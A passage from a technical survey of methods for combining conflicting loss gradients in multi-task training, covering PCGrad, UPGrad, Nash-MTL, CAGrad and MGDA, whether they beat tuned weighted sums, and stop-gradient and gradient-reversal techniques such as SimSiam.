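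In the example, g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.3·(−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and g₂ becomes (−3, 1) + 3·(1, 0) = (0, 1). Their average is (0.05, 0.65). Yu and colleagues use the sum, which is twice as long and points the same way. The average lowers loss 1 at a rate of 0.05 and loss 2 at a rate of 0.5. PCGrad needs one backward pass per loss and the inner products between gradients, but no solver.

Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, treat all these methods as versions of one procedure. It stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix, called the Jacobian, and applies some rule that turns the matrix into a single step. Their own rule, UPGrad, is

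d = (1/m) Σᵢ π(gᵢ)

where m is the number of losses and π(g) is the vector closest to g among all the conflict-free directions. An average of conflict-free directions is again conflict-free, so UPGrad never raises a loss to first order.

For two losses, UPGrad and PCGrad give steps in the same direction. After PCGrad removes the component of g₁ along g₂, the result has an inner product of zero with g₂ and |g₁|² sin²φ with g₁, where φ is the angle between the gradients. Neither value is negative, so the result is conflict-free. No conflict-free vector is closer to g₁, so UPGrad projects g₁ to the same vector. The steps differ only in length, because PCGrad adds the projected gradients and UPGrad averages them.

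With three losses, removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* gives a counterexample:

g₁ = (1, √3, z),  g₂ = (−2, 0, z),  g₃ = (1, −√3, z)

with z = 0.1. Each pair has an inner product of −1.99. Start with g₁ and remove its conflict with g₂, then its conflict with g₃. The result is about (0.75, 0.45, 0.22), which conflicts with g₂ again, and PCGrad does not go back to check. If it handles the other two gradients in numerical order too, the average of the three results is about (0, −0.28, 0.22). Its inner product with g₁ is −0.47, so the step raises loss 1. The plain average, (0, 0, 0.1), would have lowered all three losses. Drawing the order at random for each gradient helps little here, since six of the eight possible combinations of orders produce such a conflict. UPGrad gives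 about (0, 0, 0.30), which lowers all three. The framework also describes a repaired PCGrad that repeats its projections until no conflict remains, though the result still depends on the order.

UPGrad does not have to search the space of parameters for the closest vector. For each loss i it solves a small problem in the weights:

minimise |Σⱼ vⱼgⱼ|² with vᵢ ≥ 1 and every other vⱼ ≥ 0

In the two-gradient example, the solutions are (1, 0.3) for loss 1 and (3, 1) for loss 2. Averaging them gives the weights α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 0.65. Finding the weights requires only the inner products of the gradients, which Quinton and Rey's software accumulates layer by layer without storing all the gradients in full. One ordinary backward pass through the weighted loss then produces the step. In their tests, which treated each training example as a separate loss, this method used 87% to 93% less memory than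 storing every gradient.

Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's losses converge to the Pareto front when the losses are convex and smooth (their gradients do not change too abruptly). The proof also requires that the front is closed and bounded, that for every setting some Pareto optimal setting is at least as good on every loss, and that the weights stay bounded. Convergence to the front is a stronger result than reaching a Pareto stationary point, because it rules out the stall that affects MGDA. If g₁ shrinks towards zero in UPGrad, only its own contribution to the average shrinks.

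Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two convex losses if their sum is smooth and the step size is small enough. Training then ends either at the minimum of the sum or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. Exactly opposed gradients kept w at 1 in the small network. Yu and colleagues argue that gradients from random batches are almost never exactly opposed. That keeps the parameters moving, but is no reason to expect them to move towards the minimum of the sum.

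### Nash-MTL: a bargain between the losses

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, borrow their rule from game theory. Each loss is a player that gains gᵢ·d from a step d, and if the players fail to agree, the parameters stay where they are. John Nash showed that four conditions single out one agreement. No other agreement may be better for one player and no worse for the rest, the players' order must not matter, removing options that nobody chose must not change the outcome, and neither must a change in the units of anyone's gain. The agreement that meets all four maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently

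log(g₁·d) + log(g₂·d) with |d| no larger than a fixed limit

Up to its length, the solution satisfies αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·d), so a loss that gains little gets a large weight. For any number of losses, with the gradients as the columns of a matrix G, this reads

GᵀGα = 1/α

where 1/α takes the reciprocal of each weight. In the example, the two equations are

α₁² − 3α₁α₂ = 1 and 10α₂² − 3α₁α₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives α₁ = √10·α₂. Substituting this back gives α₁ ≈ 4.41 and α₂ ≈ 1.40, so the step is d ≈ (0.23, 1.40). It lowers loss 1 at a rate of 0.23 and loss 2 at a rate of 0.72, in proportion to the lengths of their gradients. Navon and colleagues note that with two losses, the method amounts to scaling each gradient to length 1 and adding them.

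With more losses there is no such formula, so Nash-MTL approximates the weights at each step by solving up to 20 convex problems in sequence. It also needs a separate gradient for every loss. Sener and Koltun's single-pass shortcut badly damages Nash-MTL's results, so Navon and colleagues save time by recomputing the weights less often. On a benchmark of ten simulated robot tasks, plain training took 7.3 seconds per episode, PCGrad 9.7, CAGrad 20.9 and Nash-MTL 40.7. Recomputing the weights every 100 steps cut Nash-MTL's time to 7.9 seconds but lowered its success rate from 0.91 to 0.87.

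Since αᵢ(gᵢ·d) = 1 for every loss, |d|² equals the number of losses, so d has length √2 in every two-loss problem. This length doesn't shrink as training approaches a solution, so the step size has to. Navon and colleagues' proof uses a step size that falls as the weights αᵢ grow. It also assumes smooth losses with a lower bound, bounded regions of low loss, and gradients that are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) except at Pareto stationary points. Under these assumptions, a subsequence of the parameter settings that training visits converges to a Pareto stationary point. For convex losses, they claim convergence to a Pareto optimal point, which *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* describes as only weakly Pareto optimal. The framework avoids the assumptions about independence and bounded regions by rescaling the weights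 to add up to 1. In its experiments, this rescaling also made training much steadier.

*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) lets a designer give the losses different importance in the bargain by multiplying each logarithm by a preference pᵢ, where the preferences add up to 1. In the example, setting p₁ to 0.75 and p₂ to 0.25 raises α₁/α₂ from 3.16 to about 3.25. The ratio stays between 3 and 3⅓ for any positive preferences, because the logarithms rule out every step that would raise a loss. The preferences therefore affect the path training takes, but they cannot move it off a Pareto stationary point that the designer dislikes.

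### CAGrad: staying close to the average

Conflict-averse gradient descent, CAGrad, accepts some conflict in order to keep a fixed goal. Write g₀ for the average gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, choose the step that is best for the worst-off loss among all steps near g₀:

maximise minᵢ gᵢ·d with |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

The constant c sets how far d may stray. At c = 0 the method is plain gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows without limit its direction approaches MGDA's. Instead of searching over d, the method finds weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and minimise

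g_w·g₀ + c|g₀||g_w|, where g_w = Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ

and then takes d = g₀ + c|g₀|g_w/|g_w|.

In the example |g₀| is about 1.12, so with c = 0.5 the step can move up to 0.56 away from (−1, 0.5). Loss 1 improves less than loss 2 everywhere in that circle, so all the weight goes to g₁ and the step moves along it to d ≈ (−0.44, 0.5). Loss 1 still rises, at a rate of 0.44 instead of 1, and loss 2 falls at a rate of 1.82. To contain a step that does not raise loss 1, the circle needs a radius of at least 1, which requires a c of about 0.89. At c = 0.9 the step is about (0.006, 0.5), and both losses fall. Once c reaches 1 the circle always contains the zero step, which raises no loss, so the best step can never conflict with any gradient.

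The restriction to c below 1 is what preserves the goal. If every loss is smooth and the step size is small enough, each step lowers the average loss by at least

½η(1 − c²)|g₀|²

The average loss has a lower bound, so g₀ must shrink to zero, and training converges to stationary points of the average loss. These are minima if the losses are convex. When c is 1 or more, Liu and colleagues show only that the method stops at Pareto stationary points.

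CAGrad needs a gradient for every loss and a small optimisation over the weights. To save time, Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for a random sample of the losses and treat the rest as one group. The guarantee still holds because the step must stay within the same distance of g₀. This version was about twice as fast as PCGrad on a benchmark of 10 robot tasks, with 4 sampled, and about five times as fast on one of 50, with 8 sampled.

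### How the directions differ

The steps have very different lengths, so the fairest comparison is how fast each loss falls per unit of step length. The last column shows how multiplying loss 2 by ten, for instance by changing its units, affects the weights. The ratio in that column is still relative to the original g₂.

| Method | α₁/α₂ | Fall in L₁ | Fall in L₂ | α₁/α₂ after L₂ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
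| Average | 1 | −0.89 | 3.13 | 0.1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.12 | −0.66 | 2.73 | 1.63 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | 3.08 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| Nash-MTL | 3.16 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 3.16 |
| MGDA | 3.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 3.32 |

PCGrad, UPGrad, Nash-MTL and MGDA all come out between 3 and 3⅓, but they divide the gains differently. PCGrad and UPGrad give more weight to a longer gradient, so most of the gain goes to loss 2. MGDA makes the two losses fall equally and reduces loss 1 the most of the four. After the change of units, it equalises the falls in L₁ and 10·L₂, which favours loss 1 even more. Only Nash-MTL is unaffected by the change. A designer who picks MGDA to avoid choosing weights still makes a choice through the units of the losses.

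### What each method optimises

*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* explains why so many different rules converge. Suppose that d is a weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and that it is also conflict-free. Then

|d|² = Σᵢ αᵢ(gᵢ·d) ≤ Σᵢ gᵢ·d

because no αᵢ is larger than 1 and no gᵢ·d is negative. The right-hand side is the rate at which the sum of the losses falls. That sum cannot fall forever, so d must shrink to zero, and a weighted average of the gradients that is close to zero means the point is almost Pareto stationary. For smooth losses, the guaranteed distance from stationarity after T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The argument treats each step separately, which means that training can even switch between conflict-free methods and still converge. It assumes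 exact gradients, and the framework leaves gradients from random batches to future work.

The proof relies on the sum falling, but training stops where d vanishes, which may be far from the sum's minimum. In the small network with both heads fixed at 1, every w from 0 to 3 is Pareto optimal, and the equally weighted sum is lowest at 1.5. Starting from w = 5, MGDA moves down to 3 and stops. PCGrad and UPGrad stop within one step of crossing 3, because the two gradients are exactly opposed from there on. Starting from w = −2, all three stop at or just above 0. CAGrad with c below 1 reaches 1.5 from either side, so its trade-off depends on the average loss rather than on the starting point, which determines the trade-off for the conflict-free methods.

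Quinton and Rey's single backward pass differentiates the weighted loss Σᵢ αᵢLᵢ while treating the weights as constants, although the weights depend on the gradients and therefore on θ. The step is thus a semi-gradient, with a stop-gradient on the weights. Each step follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses, but the weights change from one step to the next.

### Conflict that returns inside the optimiser

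These guarantees mostly concern plain steps of the form θ ← θ − ηd. In practice, programmers usually hand d to an optimiser such as Adam, as Yu and colleagues suggest doing with PCGrad. Adam keeps a running average m of the past directions and a running average v of their squares, separately for each parameter, and then steps along

u = m/√v

so that parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, m equals d and v equals d². Every coordinate of u is then 1 or −1.

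In the two-gradient example, the directions from MGDA, PCGrad, UPGrad and Nash-MTL all have two positive coordinates, so on the first step Adam turns each of them into (1, 1). The inner product of that step with g₂ is −2, so loss 2 goes up, even though the four original directions protect against this. CAGrad's direction and the plain average both become (−1, 1).

*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) names this problem and states when an optimiser avoids it. Suppose the optimiser computes u = Pd + b at a given step, where the matrix P rescales the direction and b comes from past steps or from a rule that shrinks the parameters. Then u is conflict-free for every conflict-free d exactly when b is conflict-free and each Pᵀgᵢ is a combination of the gradients with non-negative weights. Plain gradient descent always meets this condition because it only multiplies d by a positive number. Scaling each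 coordinate separately generally violates it. Momentum can violate it too, because it adds old directions that were chosen for the gradients at earlier points.

The paper measures how often the optimiser turns a conflict-free direction into a conflicting step in networks that solve physics equations. The directions come from a method called ConFIG and are always conflict-free, so any conflict in the final step must come from the optimiser. On three equations, each split into two or three losses, plain gradient descent never produced a conflicting step, while momentum did so on 51% to 86% of steps and Adam on 13% to 65%.

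The proposed remedy, gradient–update alignment, moves the projection to the end. It replaces the optimiser's proposed step u with the closest conflict-free step before changing any parameters. In the example, the closest such step to (1, 1) by ordinary distance is (0.4, 1.2), which lowers loss 1 and leaves loss 2 unchanged to first order. The published version measures distance using Adam's own scaling of the parameters. It also moves Adam's running averages part of the way towards values that would have produced the corrected step. Replacing the averages outright did worse and, in one setting, made training unstable.

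With this correction, no applied step conflicted, and the average error of the networks' solutions fell in every setting, by a median of 42% with two losses and 62% with three. Projection can also change the length of a step, so the paper compared corrected and uncorrected steps of the same length, taken from the same state of training. The corrected step was better for the worst-off loss in 93% of the comparisons. Adam with the correction but no gradient-combining method beat every uncorrected combining method in 4 of 10 settings, which suggests that where training removes the conflict can matter as much as the rule it uses. The correction adds training time but little memory.

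However, the correction can hinder the joint goal. In the small network with fixed heads, every nonzero step from w = 1 creates a conflict, so the correction would hold the network there. This would happen even if the underlying method were CAGrad or plain Adam on the equally weighted sum, both of which would otherwise continue towards 1.5. The paper acknowledges that strictly banning first-order conflict may exclude steps that would help later. Accuracy on physics equations is a weak test for this problem, because one solution can satisfy all the losses at once.

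### What speaks for each method

PCGrad is the simplest method to add to existing code because it has no constant to tune and needs no solver. With two losses, it also has UPGrad's guarantee. With three or more, UPGrad is preferable for this guarantee when no loss should rise and training should continue after one loss has converged.

The case for Nash-MTL is strongest when the losses have units that can't be compared. It is the slowest of the five methods unless it reuses gradient weights from earlier steps, but with two losses, normalising the gradients and adding them gives the same direction. For a step of a given length, MGDA gives the largest improvement to the loss that improves least. The length of its step is also the standard measure of how far a point is from Pareto stationarity, so a designer can compute it occasionally while training with another method.

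With c below 1, CAGrad is the only one of the five methods that still optimizes a stated objective, so it is the natural choice when the joint goal is to minimize the average loss. However, it adds a constant, c, that has to be chosen. Liu and colleagues tried nine values and settled on 0.4 for one image dataset and 0.2 for another. They also note that g₀ can be the gradient of a different objective, but leave this for later work. A weighted sum of the losses with unequal weights could be used directly as that objective.

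If output B should follow output A without A adapting to B, the designer could set g₀ to the gradient of A's loss alone. The proof would still hold, and the trunk would converge to a stationary point of A's loss. B would affect only the path it takes to get there. But the permitted distance from g₀ shrinks to zero along with g₀, so once A has converged, B can no longer train the trunk.

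## Whether combining gradients beats a tuned weighted sum

Most methods that combine gradients need a separate backward pass for every loss. The extra computation is only worthwhile if these methods train a better network than a weighted sum does. Early papers on the methods reported that they did. Two studies from 2022 then tuned the weighted sum more carefully and found little or no advantage. More recent studies on robots and physics equations again found an advantage for some of the combining methods, but they tested the weighted sum less thoroughly.

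### The gains reported for PCGrad

Yu and colleagues reported their largest gain on Meta-World, a benchmark in which one network controls a simulated robot arm on 10 or 50 tasks. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm could not learn half of the tasks in either version. Adding PCGrad let it solve all 10 tasks in the small version and about 70% of the 50 in the large one. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but it needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

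The gains on images were smaller. On CIFAR-100, which Yu and colleagues split into 20 classification tasks, adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On photographs of rooms, adding it to another architecture gave the best score on 8 of 9 measures, although the figures for the competing methods came from an earlier paper. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face images with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA, but the comparison did not include a weighted sum.

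Yu and colleagues also tested whether the direction of PCGrad's step mattered or only its length. On Meta-World, taking only the length from PCGrad worked much worse than taking only the direction. PCGrad also beat GradNorm, a method that adjusts the loss weights during training. These tests show that step length can't explain the gain. But changing the weights in a weighted sum also changes the direction, and neither test compared PCGrad with carefully tuned fixed weights.

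### Better regularisation for the plain sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, chose the cheapest possible baseline, a sum in which every loss has a weight of 1. They compared it with PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods:

- IMTL takes a step that has the same cosine with every gradient.
- GradDrop randomly removes entries of the gradients where their signs disagree.
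- Random loss weighting draws new weights at every step.

All methods used the same networks and the same procedure for choosing a model on validation data before evaluating it on test data. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues tuned the penalty on large parameters separately for each method and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

No method consistently beat the plain sum on CelebA, overlapping handwritten digits or street scenes, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data on CelebA, but only 30% longer on street scenes, which have far fewer tasks.

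For Meta-World, Kurin and colleagues kept a larger store of past experience, penalised large parameters in the controller and normalised the rewards. With these changes, the plain sum performed about as well as the methods that combine gradients. PCGrad's average on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad, MGDA and GradDrop each took more than a week. They believe the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards had not been normalised.

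Kurin and colleagues suggest that combining methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. When they removed the explicit regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum and most of its competitors quickly drove every task's training loss towards its lowest possible value, so the plain sum could minimise the losses together. The combining methods started to overfit later than the plain sum, but stopping the plain sum early gave comparable accuracy. A version of GradDrop that ignored the signs of the gradients also closely matched the original, which is evidence against the idea that GradDrop helps by resolving conflicts between gradients. They call their account partial and do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse.

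### Sweeping the weights

The other study also varied the weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into two languages at once. They kept the networks small, at 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete for capacity. They set the weights through sampling, so if 30% of the training examples are in French, French has a weight of 0.3 in the expected loss. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates.

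They compared these models with PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm, IMTL and random weights. Every method used the Adam optimiser with the same batch size and number of steps, and they tuned the learning rate for each. For French with Chinese and French with German, every method gave results on the curve that the weighted sums had traced. In most runs, the weights that the combining methods assigned to the two losses barely changed during training.

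PCGrad's rule shows how this can happen. With two losses, its step is α₁g₁ + α₂g₂, where

α₁ = 1 + (|g₂|/|g₁|)·max(0, −cos φ)

and swapping 1 and 2 gives α₂. The weights depend only on the angle between the gradients and the ratio of their lengths. Suppose g₂ stays three times as long as g₁ and the cosine stays at −0.2. Then α₁ is 1.6 and α₂ is about 1.07, so PCGrad is simply a weighted sum with a 60:40 split.

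The results for French with Romanian were different, because there were only about 610,000 Romanian examples and 41 million French ones. The training losses again formed a single trade-off curve, but on test data one weighting, close to a 30:70 split, was best for both languages. Only the weighted sum reached that split, while the combining methods stayed near equal weights and did significantly worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are good regularisers.

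Xin and colleagues also tested using the extra computation for a larger network instead. Computing separate gradients for MGDA cut the training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran faster, at 5.5 steps per second, and improved on the small network at every trade-off between French and Chinese.

On street scenes, the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss. Most of the best weighted sums gave segmentation a weight below 0.2, and they clearly beat the combining methods. Kurin and colleagues had found equal weights good enough on the same dataset. Their result may differ because they could select a different stage of training for each measure, so no single network had to do well on all of them.

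### How much the reported numbers vary

CelebA shows how unreliable comparisons between papers can be. These are average error rates in percent, most of them from a list that Xin and colleagues compiled:

| Source | Weighted sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |
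| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |

Yu and colleagues reran Sener and Koltun's code to get their MGDA figure, which is 0.70 points higher than the original. That difference is larger than PCGrad's 0.26-point lead over MGDA. Whether results come from validation or test data matters about as much. Xin and colleagues' errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on validation data, and Kurin and colleagues list the PCGrad paper among those that reported validation results.

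The learning rate is another source of error. Researchers often try only three values, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues simulated nine searches of this kind with different starting values. The best result varied six to seven times as much between searches as between runs with different random seeds. Error bars based on seeds alone leave out the variation between searches, so a lucky choice of learning rates can look like a real improvement.

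The ranking also depends on how the joint goal weights the languages. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the translation score and Chinese for 10%, but PCGrad did better when they counted equally. A well-chosen weighted sum beat both methods for every weighting of the score.

### Objections to the 2022 results

Xin and colleagues ran all their translation experiments with two tasks, which may be the easiest case for a weighted sum. In the linear networks Hu and colleagues studied, a weighted sum can miss Pareto optimal solutions only when there are three or more tasks. That result may not apply to real translation networks, which are not linear, but it is a reason to repeat the experiments with more tasks. Kurin and colleagues tested 40 and 50 tasks but did not vary the weights. Neither they nor Xin and colleagues tested CAGrad or Nash-MTL.

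Adam and momentum can turn a conflict-free direction into a conflicting step. Xin and colleagues used Adam for translation and momentum for CelebA, so their results apply to combining methods as people normally use them, and steps that really are conflict-free might do better. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* offers some support for this. On CelebA, with between 2 and 40 tasks, removing conflict after the optimiser had computed the step improved the classification score in six of seven settings. However, the comparison was with the same combining method without the correction, and a tuned weighted sum might have done just as well.

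A more practical objection is that sweeping the weights takes many training runs. For two languages, Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to trace the curve. PCGrad needs only one run for each of the six learning rates. If each run takes about 2.4 times as long, as it did for MGDA, the six together take as long as about 14 ordinary runs. The gap widens with more tasks. In steps of one tenth, three tasks have 36 possible weightings and four have 84. Xin and colleagues agree that a full grid generally takes too much compute. A combining method can save compute if the trade-off it happens to find is acceptable. However, the plain sum takes even less compute and also gives just one trade-off.

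### Robots with many rewards

Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, studied robots whose reward is a sum of many terms. Some terms reward success at the task, and others, called regularisers, discourage unrealistic or inefficient movement. Their method, GCR-PPO, modifies a standard algorithm called PPO:

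1. It predicts the future value of each reward term separately.
2. It uses these predictions to compute one gradient per term.
3. It applies PCGrad with a priority rule. When a task gradient conflicts with a regulariser's gradient, only the regulariser's gradient loses its opposing component.

On 13 standard tasks, GCR-PPO raised the total reward by an average of 4.6%. The improvement was statistically significant on four tasks, and one task got significantly worse. The four tasks that improved significantly also had the most conflict, measured by the average number of pairs of reward terms whose gradients conflicted. Across all 13 tasks, the rank correlation between conflict and improvement was 0.74. Most of the average gain came from two tasks, one with a humanoid (19%) and one with a robot called Digit (34%). The other 11 tasks gained about 0.6% on average.

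Munn and colleagues then gave a running humanoid as many as four extra objectives, such as stride length and energy use, and a throwing humanoid as many as six. GCR-PPO's average gain was 80% for running but only 2.6% for throwing. Without the priority rule, GCR-PPO removed conflict symmetrically, and its gain for running shrank to 30.5%, while its score for throwing was 65% below that of ordinary PPO.

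GCR-PPO sometimes achieved a higher total reward than ordinary PPO, even though PPO tries to maximise that weighted sum directly. These gains are therefore more than a move along a trade-off curve. They suggest that PPO had settled on a poor solution, often one that satisfied a single reward term.

Munn and colleagues tuned one setting, a bonus for varied actions, separately for each method and task. On the standard tasks they kept the other default settings, which suit PPO. But they report no sweep of the reward weights, so the tuning was only partly equal. One test would be to train ordinary PPO with smaller weights on the regularisers and score it on the original reward. If it matched GCR-PPO, the priority rule would add little beyond reweighting. The method is practical to run, since the worst slowdown was 54%.

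### Networks that solve physics equations

Since one solution can satisfy all the losses of a physics equation, the methods differ here mainly in how close training gets to it. Yoon and colleagues compared ten methods on five equations, with three runs each. Their own method scales every gradient to length 1 and then, like MGDA, takes the shortest weighted average. These are some of the errors relative to the size of the true solution:

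| Equation | Adam | PCGrad | MGDA | Yoon and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 0.031 | 0.0075 | 0.75 | 0.0072 |
| Kovasznay flow | 0.0044 | 0.0057 | 0.0095 | 0.0017 |
| Burgers' | 0.17 | 0.071 | 0.13 | 0.060 |
| Heat | 2.98 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Klein–Gordon | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.022 |

Yoon and colleagues' method had a lower average error than ordinary Adam on all five equations, although on Klein–Gordon the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. PCGrad beat Adam on three equations, and MGDA did so on two. So the choice of combining method matters a great deal, and some methods do worse than ordinary Adam.

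Adam's relative error of 2.98 on the heat equation means that training failed, since a network that outputs zero everywhere has a relative error of 1. Beating that run is weak evidence that a method would beat a well-tuned weighted sum. The comparison does include two methods that adjust the loss weights automatically, and neither was consistently better than Adam, but its results include no sweep of fixed weights. Unequal gradient sizes are a known problem in these networks, so fixed weights chosen to even them out would be a natural baseline.

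### Language models with several rewards

The evidence for language models is weaker. Lu and Jiang's controller improved accuracy on mathematics problems while shifting most of the weight to accuracy, but they compared it with a weighted sum that kept equal weights. Comparing it with a fixed sum that uses the controller's final weights from the start would show whether the controller itself helped.

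The same test applies to methods that use separate gradients. Yoon and colleagues explain that GAPO, a method for aligning language models with several objectives, divides each gradient by a power of its length and then applies MGDA. Shorter gradients then count for more, and a designer can partly reproduce this effect by raising the weights of the corresponding losses.

### When separate gradients are worth their cost

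The baseline to beat first is a weighted sum with the same tuning effort as its competitor. A designer can build it in three steps:

1. Put the losses or rewards on a common scale. Then tune the learning rate on a fine grid, together with the regularisation and the point at which training stops.
2. Sweep the weights, starting from equal ones. With many outputs, vary only the weights of those that do badly.
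3. Try a larger network that takes as long to train as the combining method would.

The most useful measurement compares each output's training loss with the loss it reaches when the network trains on that output alone. If the two are close for every output, as they probably were on CelebA, the network can already fit all the outputs at once, and any remaining problem is overfitting. Separate gradients are worth trying if one output's training loss stays well above its single-task value at every weighting that keeps the other outputs' losses acceptable.

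The gradients should also conflict more than noise can explain. Checking this adds little compute because it needs separate gradients only once every few hundred steps. The check should use the same optimiser as the real training run. In one experiment in *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, the gradients of two losses conflicted on every step under plain gradient descent but on only 41% of steps under Adam.

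If a combining method then does better, the designer should record the weight it gives each loss during training. If these weights hardly change, a weighted sum using their averages will probably do as well with a fraction of the compute. That fixed sum is still the right control if the weights do change, and the combining method justifies its extra compute if it beats the sum on the joint goal across several seeds and learning rates.

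An asymmetric goal is an exception, because no finite weights can make output B follow output A without also pulling A towards B. Munn and colleagues' priority rule comes closer to this goal by removing the part of a lower-priority gradient that opposes a higher-priority one. But unlike blocking a path, the rule needs a separate gradient for every loss.

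## Blocking gradient paths between outputs

Unlike Munn and colleagues' priority rule, a stop-gradient doesn't require separate gradients, but the designer has to decide where to put it. A loss's gradient often reaches a shared trunk by several paths, and blocking the obvious one can leave others open.

### Where to cut

The simplest place is between the trunk and a head. In pseudocode, with sg for the stop-gradient:

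```
h   = trunk(x)
y_A = head_A(h)
y_B = head_B(sg(h))
```

The trunk now trains as it would without head B, so B can use only the features that A's loss produces.

A cut on one side of a consistency term is narrower:

```
loss = loss_A(y_A) + loss_B(y_B) + k * (y_B - sg(y_A))**2
```

With a stop-gradient on y_A, the penalty pulls B's output toward A's without directly pulling A's toward B's. Putting the stop-gradient on y_B instead would pull A toward B. If the goal is to move B toward A while leaving A unchanged, a stop-gradient on y_A may not be enough, because the penalty's gradient can still reach the shared trunk through y_B.

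A designer can also cut between blocks of layers and give each block its own loss:

```
z1   = block_1(x)
z2   = block_2(sg(z1))
loss = loss_1(z1) + loss_2(z2)
```

*ERASE* (2026), a method for training recommendation systems faster, takes this scheme from the Forward-Forward algorithm, where a block's loss can depend on the sum of its squared outputs. Each block's gradient can be computed from its own loss before the network's final loss is available, but the early blocks aren't trained to produce outputs that help the later ones.

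These cuts treat every training example alike. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses masks that depend on the example:

```
m = mask_for(example)        # one entry per unit: 1 = open, 0 = closed
h = m * h + (1 - m) * sg(h)
```

The value of h stays the same, but the gradient passes only through units whose mask entry is 1. It then continues into all the earlier layers, so those layers need their own masks if the example should not change them. In one application, Cloud and colleagues confined what a network learned from certain data to a chosen region, then deleted that region to remove what it had learned from that data.

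A stop-gradient can also be applied to a weight in the loss. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model that reasons about images in continuous vectors, and weight the loss at each position by a number the model computes. Without a stop-gradient on these weights, training could lower the loss by shrinking them instead of improving the vectors.

Gradients can also be blocked selectively in a computation that repeats. *CogniEdit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an image editor that removes noise over many steps, each of which corrects the current image x using a network's output. The method blocks the gradient at the network's input but lets it flow through x itself, so the gradient travels back from step to step without passing through the network each time.

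### Reversing a gradient instead of cutting it

A cut multiplies the gradient on a path by zero. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015, multiplies it by a negative number, −k, and leaves the forward value alone. A programmer can build it from a stop-gradient:

```
h_rev = (1 + k) * sg(h) - k * h
```

Head B still learns to predict its target from h_rev, but its loss updates the trunk to make that prediction worse. Ganin and Lempitsky used gradient reversal to remove information about an image's source dataset from its features.

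The small network with one shared parameter w shows the difference. At w = 1, its two losses have gradients of −2 and 1. With the heads fixed, a step size of 0.1 and k = 1, one step gives:

| Path from L₂ to the trunk | New w | New L₂ (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.1 | 0.605 |
| Cut | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Reversed | 1.3 | 0.845 |

Blocking a gradient path does not remove information from the trunk. If training on output A leaves something in the trunk's representation h that helps head B, head B can still learn to use it. Removing that information requires gradient reversal or a similar method, which trains the trunk and head B against each other and can make training unstable.

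### SimSiam: one cut prevents collapse

Self-supervised learning offers the clearest measurement of what a single stop-gradient can do. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained an image network without labels by making it give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Their method, SimSiam, works as follows:

1. An encoder f turns the two versions into vectors z₁ and z₂.
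2. A small extra network h, the predictor, computes p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂).
3. The loss rewards agreement between each prediction and the other version's vector, with a stop-gradient on the vector:

L = −½cos(p₁, sg(z₂)) − ½cos(p₂, sg(z₁))

The lowest possible loss is −1, which an encoder can reach by giving every image the same vector. This failure, called collapse, makes the encoder's output useless.

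Chen and He trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The classifier reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. Training that diverges can also end at chance, so they looked at the outputs. With the full gradient, the loss had quickly reached its minimum possible value of −1, and the outputs no longer varied between images.

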